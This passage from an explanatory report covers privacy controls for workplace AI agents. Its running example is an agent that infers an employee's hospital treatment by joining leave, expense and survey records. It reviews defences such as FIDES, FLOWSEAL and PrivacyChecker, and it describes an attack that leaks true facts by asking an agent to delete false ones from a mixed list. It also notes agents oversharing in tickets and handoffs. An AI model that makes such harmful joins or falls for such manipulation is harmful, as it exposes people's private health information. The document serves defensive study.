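Permission checks also depend on accurate permissions. Liu and colleagues describe a filter that used AI to infer what each role should see. Its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter.

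None of these checks protects Dana, because the manager is allowed to read all four stores. Only 16 of the 118 studies considered a threat from someone who, like the manager, had permission to use the system.

### Purposes attached to records

Purpose-based access control adds the reason for reading to the permission check. Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li set out a version for databases in 2005. Each piece of data carries a list of allowed and prohibited purposes, and a prohibition overrides a permission. The purposes form a tree, so permission for "managing staff" also covers narrower purposes, such as arranging cover. The user states a purpose, and the system checks that the user's role allows it before opening any data marked for that purpose.

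Dana's employer could label each record with its permitted uses: the leave calendar for arranging cover and checking claims, the receipts for repaying costs and checking claims, the badge log for emergencies, and the survey for measuring morale. An agent preparing a staffing plan would then open only the calendar, so neither harmful join could happen. An agent checking claims for fraud would still open both the calendar and the receipts, which together point to the hospital.

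Establishing a request's purpose is the hard part. A manager who types "tell me about Dana's absences" hasn't picked a purpose from a list, so the agent or some other software has to classify the request. The employer could also defeat the control by marking every data store for "managing staff", just as it might describe its legal purposes too broadly.

Lahjouji and Colaco cite a system that enforced declared purposes across a large data warehouse by automatically generating views that mask some of the data. They argue that an agent's queries should have to obey the same rules. Labelling email would be harder than labelling database columns, because one message may deal with a project, a holiday and an illness.

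### Permissions narrowed to the task

In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) derive permissions from the user's request. Their software turns the request into a short-lived certificate that lists the kinds of action the request justifies and the records those actions may touch. The software hides any tool the certificate doesn't cover and checks each proposed call before running it. The certificate can remove permissions the agent's account has but can't add any. It is based only on the user's message, so an instruction hidden in a retrieved document can't widen it.

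For the staffing plan, the certificate might allow the agent to read only the team's leave for the next quarter. If the manager then wanted to check expense claims, the software would issue another certificate. Zhu and Wang recommend this kind of split for compound requests, such as finding duplicate records and then deleting the one the user selects. But even with separate certificates, the leave records and expense claims end up in the same context window if both tasks run in one conversation.

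Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials in which language models took part in the whole process, and their full system carried out no unsafe actions. It accepted some unsafe proposals, at rates between 9.1% and 27.3%, but held them as drafts for review. A stricter version eliminated those drafts but was substantially less useful. Holding a draft works for a deletion because somebody can still cancel it, but it doesn't work for retrieval, because once the agent has read Dana's receipts, it can use what they contain.

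The agent may also not know what it needs until it has seen some results. Zhou and Zhang note that the first permission therefore has to leave room for discovery. Sometimes even the narrowest permission is too wide. In Qiao and colleagues' expense report example, the agent can't leave out the restaurant charge.

### Removing data before the agent sees it

A separate component can remove the revealing part of a record and keep the rest. *AirGapAgent* (2024), by Bagdasarian and colleagues, is an early design of this kind. One model reads the task and the user's data, then selects the data the task needs. A second model, which talks to outsiders, receives only that selection, so nobody can extract the withheld data from it.

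In the expense case, this component could pass on the amount and date of the lunch without the guest's name. For the staffing plan, it could replace the calendar with a daily count of people at work. The planning agent could then account for one analyst being away on a certain Tuesday, but it couldn't connect the absence to anyone's receipts. The plan would be less useful if the manager needed to know which skills were missing.

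The component has to read everything to decide what to remove, so the employer has to protect its working notes and logs too. It also relies on a judgement of relevance. If the manager asked why the team keeps losing Tuesdays, Dana's parking receipts would be relevant, and the component might pass them on.

### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control lets the agent read data but restricts where the results can go. It labels each piece of data, carries the label over to anything the agent derives from that data, and checks the label before releasing anything.

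In one common scheme, the label is the set of people allowed to read the data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the rule for combining two labels. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read something derived from both:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Suppose the manager, the director and human resources may read Dana's leave dates, while the manager and the finance department may read the receipts. The calculation for anything derived from both is:

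{manager, director, human resources} ∩ {manager, finance} = {manager}

If the agent tries to send the director a plan that mentions treatment, the software blocks it because the director isn't in the combined label. It would also block a post in the team's channel, but it would let the agent tell the manager.

The conclusion that Dana is having treatment needs a stricter label than either source, perhaps {Dana, occupational health}. Taking the intersection of the source labels can never produce that label, because it removes only people who lack permission for at least one source, and the manager has permission for both. The standard rule therefore assumes the third premise of the manager's argument, that whoever may read several records may combine them.

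An employer could override the rule by assigning a stricter label whenever the sources include both the calendar and the receipts. Some systems make this easier by recording where data came from as well as who may read it. But somebody has to anticipate the combination, and the stricter label would also apply to the result of a legitimate fraud check.

#### Labels in a working agent

Costa, Köpf and colleagues built FIDES, which applies such labels to an agent (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). FIDES keeps a label for the model's current context that combines the labels of everything the model has seen (*SPA*, 2026). Before each tool call, it checks that label and the labels of the data going into the call against the tool's policy. An email goes out only if every recipient may read its contents.

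In a simple version of this scheme, the label soon becomes too restrictive. Suppose the director is allowed to read 90% of the documents an agent retrieves, and the agent reads 20 of them at random. The chance that the director is allowed to read all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In the other 88% of cases, the agent couldn't send the director anything it wrote afterwards, even a summary of a document the director had written.

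FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data from the model that plans the work. If a search result would tighten the context label, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents. If it needs information from the contents, a second model with no access to tools can read them and reply in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The employer can set a looser policy for these short answers because they carry little information.

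This would work well for the fraud check. The second model could compare the receipts with the leave calendar and answer "no" when asked whether any claim falls on a day of leave, without the planning model ever receiving the hospital's address. However, the format limits only how much information gets through, not how sensitive it is. "Is Dana having hospital treatment?" is also a yes-or-no question, and four such answers can distinguish up to 16 possibilities, which is enough to pick one author from a team of nine.

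FIDES has two other gaps that matter for Dana. Costa and colleagues check policies just before tool calls and treat a reply to the user as inconsequential, but in Dana's case the private reply is the disclosure. They note that software could check replies as well. FIDES also doesn't prevent inferences from the agent's choices, such as which tools it calls and in what order. They accept this because preventing it would rule out almost any visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

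#### What the labels cost

Labels can interfere with legitimate work. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. They argue that this comparison with unprotected agents is unfair, because those agents would need a person to approve their important actions. Their own tests counted the approvals each agent needed. They also built an agent called Prudentia, which can use the labels and policies when planning its actions. The table gives the results with OpenAI's o3-mini.

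| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels; a person approves every important action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With a newer model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, though with unlimited approvals Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). These experiments support using labels to reduce interruptions, but they tested agents against hidden instructions from attackers, not harmful joins.

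*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* tested labels as a defence against disclosure of personal information. Its system, FLOWSEAL, labels sensitive records by their owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share something, whether or not the agent identifies a privacy risk. When the labels alone aren't enough to decide, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed output. That model isn't given the conversation, so the person asking can't influence it.

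Across eight kinds of attack, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items. It scored 72.4% for usefulness on harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%. The attackers were outsiders trying to get information from someone else's agent. Dana's manager is the agent's own user, so the results apply more to a message to the director than to a private answer to the manager.

Labels also have to reach the places where agents write. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) found that agents overshared most often in tickets, and that they overshared more often in comments, notes and handoffs than in the original business records. Agents tend to describe everything they have seen in full, but the next person usually needs only a status or a next step. For example, a ticket asking for a different meeting room on Tuesdays doesn't need to mention Dana.

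### Rules against particular joins

In 1989 David Brewer and Michael Nash described the Chinese Wall policy for consultants whose clients compete with one another. Unlike an ordinary permission, it depends on what the consultant has already read. A consultant may start with any client's files. After reading one bank's files, the consultant may not open a rival bank's but may still open an oil company's.

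Dana's employer could put the leave calendar and the survey on opposite sides of such a wall. An agent that had opened the calendar to write a staffing plan couldn't then open the survey, and one that had summarised the survey couldn't look up who was away on Tuesdays. This would stop the agent from identifying Dana as the author, and it would disrupt little other work, because few ordinary tasks need both stores. A wall between the calendar and the receipts would be more disruptive, because it would block the fraud check.

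The employer also has to decide how long the wall lasts. If it lasts for one session, the manager can read the staffing plan, start a new session, ask for the survey comments and make the connection unaided. If it is permanent, the manager has to choose between arranging cover and reading the survey. The session rule is more practical. The manager can still connect the records, but the agent can't do it for them, which restores some of the practical obscurity Dana had before.

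Zhou and Zhang describe a similar system for agents, Bounded Agents, which keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the software decides on one action at a time. If two searches run together and the software checks each one before the other appears in the history, it could allow a prohibited combination.

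Shared files give agents another way to combine records that are meant to stay separate. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which concerns coding agents, argues that rules for a single session are necessary but not sufficient once agents share a workspace. One agent could copy the team's absences from the calendar to a shared folder, and another could read that file beside the survey without ever opening the calendar. To prevent this, the saved file has to carry a label so that any agent that reads it is treated as having read the calendar.

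Rules about pairs of stores are manageable to write, because twenty stores form 190 pairs, compared with more than a million combinations of two or more. But reviewing pairs misses conclusions that become convincing only when three sources are combined, such as the leave dates, receipts and badge times.

### Asking a model to judge

None of the labels on Dana's records mentions health, so software that only follows labels cannot recognise a conclusion about health. A language model might recognise one, and developers can either train the agent itself to make this judgement or add a separate check.

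Lan and colleagues (2025), whose abstract Schneier reproduces, took the first approach. They instructed models to reason about contextual integrity before deciding what to disclose, then trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers so that it produces more of them. The training needed only about 700 synthetic examples, covering varied settings and norms. It substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure in models of several sizes and families without making them worse at their tasks. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate human-annotated benchmark that covers assistants' actions as well as their words.

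PrivacyChecker (Wang et al., 2025) checks information flows while the agent is working and needs no training. A model describes each flow using the five parameters of contextual integrity, then judges whether to allow it. In Wang et al.'s tests, PrivacyChecker reduced leakage from about 33% to 8% with GPT-4o and from about 36% to 7% with DeepSeek-R1.

For the staffing answer, the check should produce something like the row for Dana's treatment in the earlier table of flows, with health as the information type and no terms that Dana accepted. A capable model would probably block the answer. The check could still miss a plan that marks Dana as possibly away on unbooked Tuesdays, because that wording doesn't mention health.

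The model's judgement also fails under attack. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* tested PrivacyChecker on a real agent connected to Gmail and Notion. The attacker asked the agent to clean up a list that mixed true and false facts about somebody. By deleting only the false ones, the agent revealed which were true. Leakage was 34.7% with PrivacyChecker and 0% with FLOWSEAL. An honest manager might well make a similar request, such as asking an agent to correct a list of the team's absences and the reasons for them.

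Other uses of model judgement have had mixed results. The instruction in the InferLink tests nearly stopped unrequested identification. Leaks remained with the privacy instructions in CI-Work, with TOP-Align's training and with voting among agents. A model's judgement can also change from one attempt to the next.

A filter that looks for copied text is more consistent, but it misses facts revealed without copying. Liu and colleagues tested one that removed any eight-word sequence matching a protected source. It eliminated long verbatim copying, yet someone who asked three questions, adapting them to the answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. No store contains the sentence "Dana is having treatment", so a copying filter would have nothing to match.

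### Logging joins and asking for approval

A join log, unlike an ordinary access log, would record the purpose of each request and which entries contributed to the answer. An auditor could then search for staffing requests whose answers drew on expense claims, without having to recognise a medical conclusion in the text.

The log would be more useful if it stored references to the entries instead of the agent's conclusions. A log of conclusions would be a searchable list of everything the agent had worked out about employees. References can still reveal a good deal, so few people should be able to read them. For example, a log entry that links Dana's leave to a hospital receipt suggests the conclusion by itself. An auditor finds the join only after the manager has read the answer, and Lahjouji and Colaco describe auditing as necessary but insufficient because it observes violations without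 preventing them.

A person could approve a join before it happens, preferably a privacy officer, who would be more independent than the manager. The manager wants the answer and already has permission to read every source, so would probably agree. The officer learns nothing about Dana if the agent asks, before retrieval, to open expense claims for a staffing plan, but a later request to tell the manager that Dana is having treatment also reveals the treatment to the officer.

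Kolluri and colleagues also cite research on confirmation fatigue, in which users become so used to security prompts that they approve them without thinking. Prudentia reduces the number of prompts by letting a user approve a whole source, such as an email containing ten tasks, instead of each action. But Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for releasing confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate often depends on the situation. A privacy officer who had permanently approved "using expense claims for planning" would have approved the join about Dana along with the harmless ones.

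### Agents from different organisations

Controls become harder to enforce when the records belong to several organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides multi-agent systems into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. At each successive tier, the organisation that deployed the agent can enforce fewer of the controls itself.

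Suppose Dana's employer hires an outside company to provide occupational health, and the two organisations' agents arrange appointments. The health company can still decide what to release, so permission checks and minimisation work as before. For example, its agent can offer a time without naming the clinic. Once the employer's agent has received that time, the health company depends on the employer's software to enforce any label attached to it. Lahjouji and Colaco call such labels sticky policies because the restrictions stay attached to the data. Sticky policies need technical standards and a contract that both organisations honour.

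Restricting access based on what an agent has already read works poorly across organisations, because neither organisation can see everything the other's agent has read. The questioner in Patil and colleagues' tests relied on a similar lack of visibility. An employer and its health provider could share reading histories, but these would reveal which employees had appointments.

Withdrawing access is difficult too. Zhou and Zhang point out that a result can remain stored after an agent loses access to the source. If Dana objected and the health company cut off the employer's agent, the appointment times could still be in the agent's memory or in a staffing plan. In the third tier, Dana's employer might not know which organisation to ask to delete the data.

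### Which control stops which failure

The table shows how the controls perform against four failures, assuming that the employer has configured each control sensibly and that the manager asks for a staffing plan.

| Control | Agent has permissions it shouldn't have | Agent identifies the survey's author | Agent infers the treatment | Answer goes to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check before search | Stops it once someone corrects the settings | No effect | No effect | No effect |
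| Limits by purpose or task | Stops reads the task doesn't need | Stops it | Stops it, but not during a fraud check | Leaves less to disclose |
| Separate minimising component | Limits what reaches the agent | Likely to stop it | Likely to stop it | Leaves less to disclose |
| Reader labels | Stop release to people the labels exclude | No effect if the manager asks | No effect if the manager asks | Stop it |
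| Wall between calendar and survey | No effect | Stops it within a session | No effect | No effect |
| Model judgement | Unreliable | Often stops it | Sometimes stops it | Often stops it |
| Join log | Helps find it later | Helps find it later | Helps find it later | Helps find it later |
| Approval by a privacy officer | Can stop it | Can stop it | Can stop it | Can stop it |

Lahjouji and Colaco give information-flow control a larger role than this table does. They advise anyone who can adopt only one advanced mechanism to choose it, because no other mechanism in their survey covers both compositional leakage and inference across a session, although they give several others at least partial credit for compositional leakage.

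Their reasoning is sound when the recipient lacks permission for one of the sources. A combined label would then catch a join that a control examining each record separately would miss. This is the case for the director, the team's channel and many exchanges between organisations. But when the recipient may read every source, ordinary reader labels permit the conclusion, however sensitive it is.

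Labels have trouble with Qiao and colleagues' expense report for a different reason. The user's manager presumably isn't allowed to read the user's calendar or search history, so labels would stop the agent from revealing the job search. But the legitimate report draws on some of the same records and would carry the same label, so the software would block it too. A system can release one sentence and withhold another from the same sources only if it examines what the sentences mean. FLOWSEAL uses a language model to do this, which brings back some of the uncertainty that labels were supposed to remove.

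For the staffing plan, limiting the agent's access by purpose protects Dana better than labels do, and it uses simpler technology. The agent never opens the receipts or the survey, so it can't combine them with the leave dates. Labels become more useful when a task needs several stores, as the fraud check does, and when the agent sends the result to somebody other than the person who asked.
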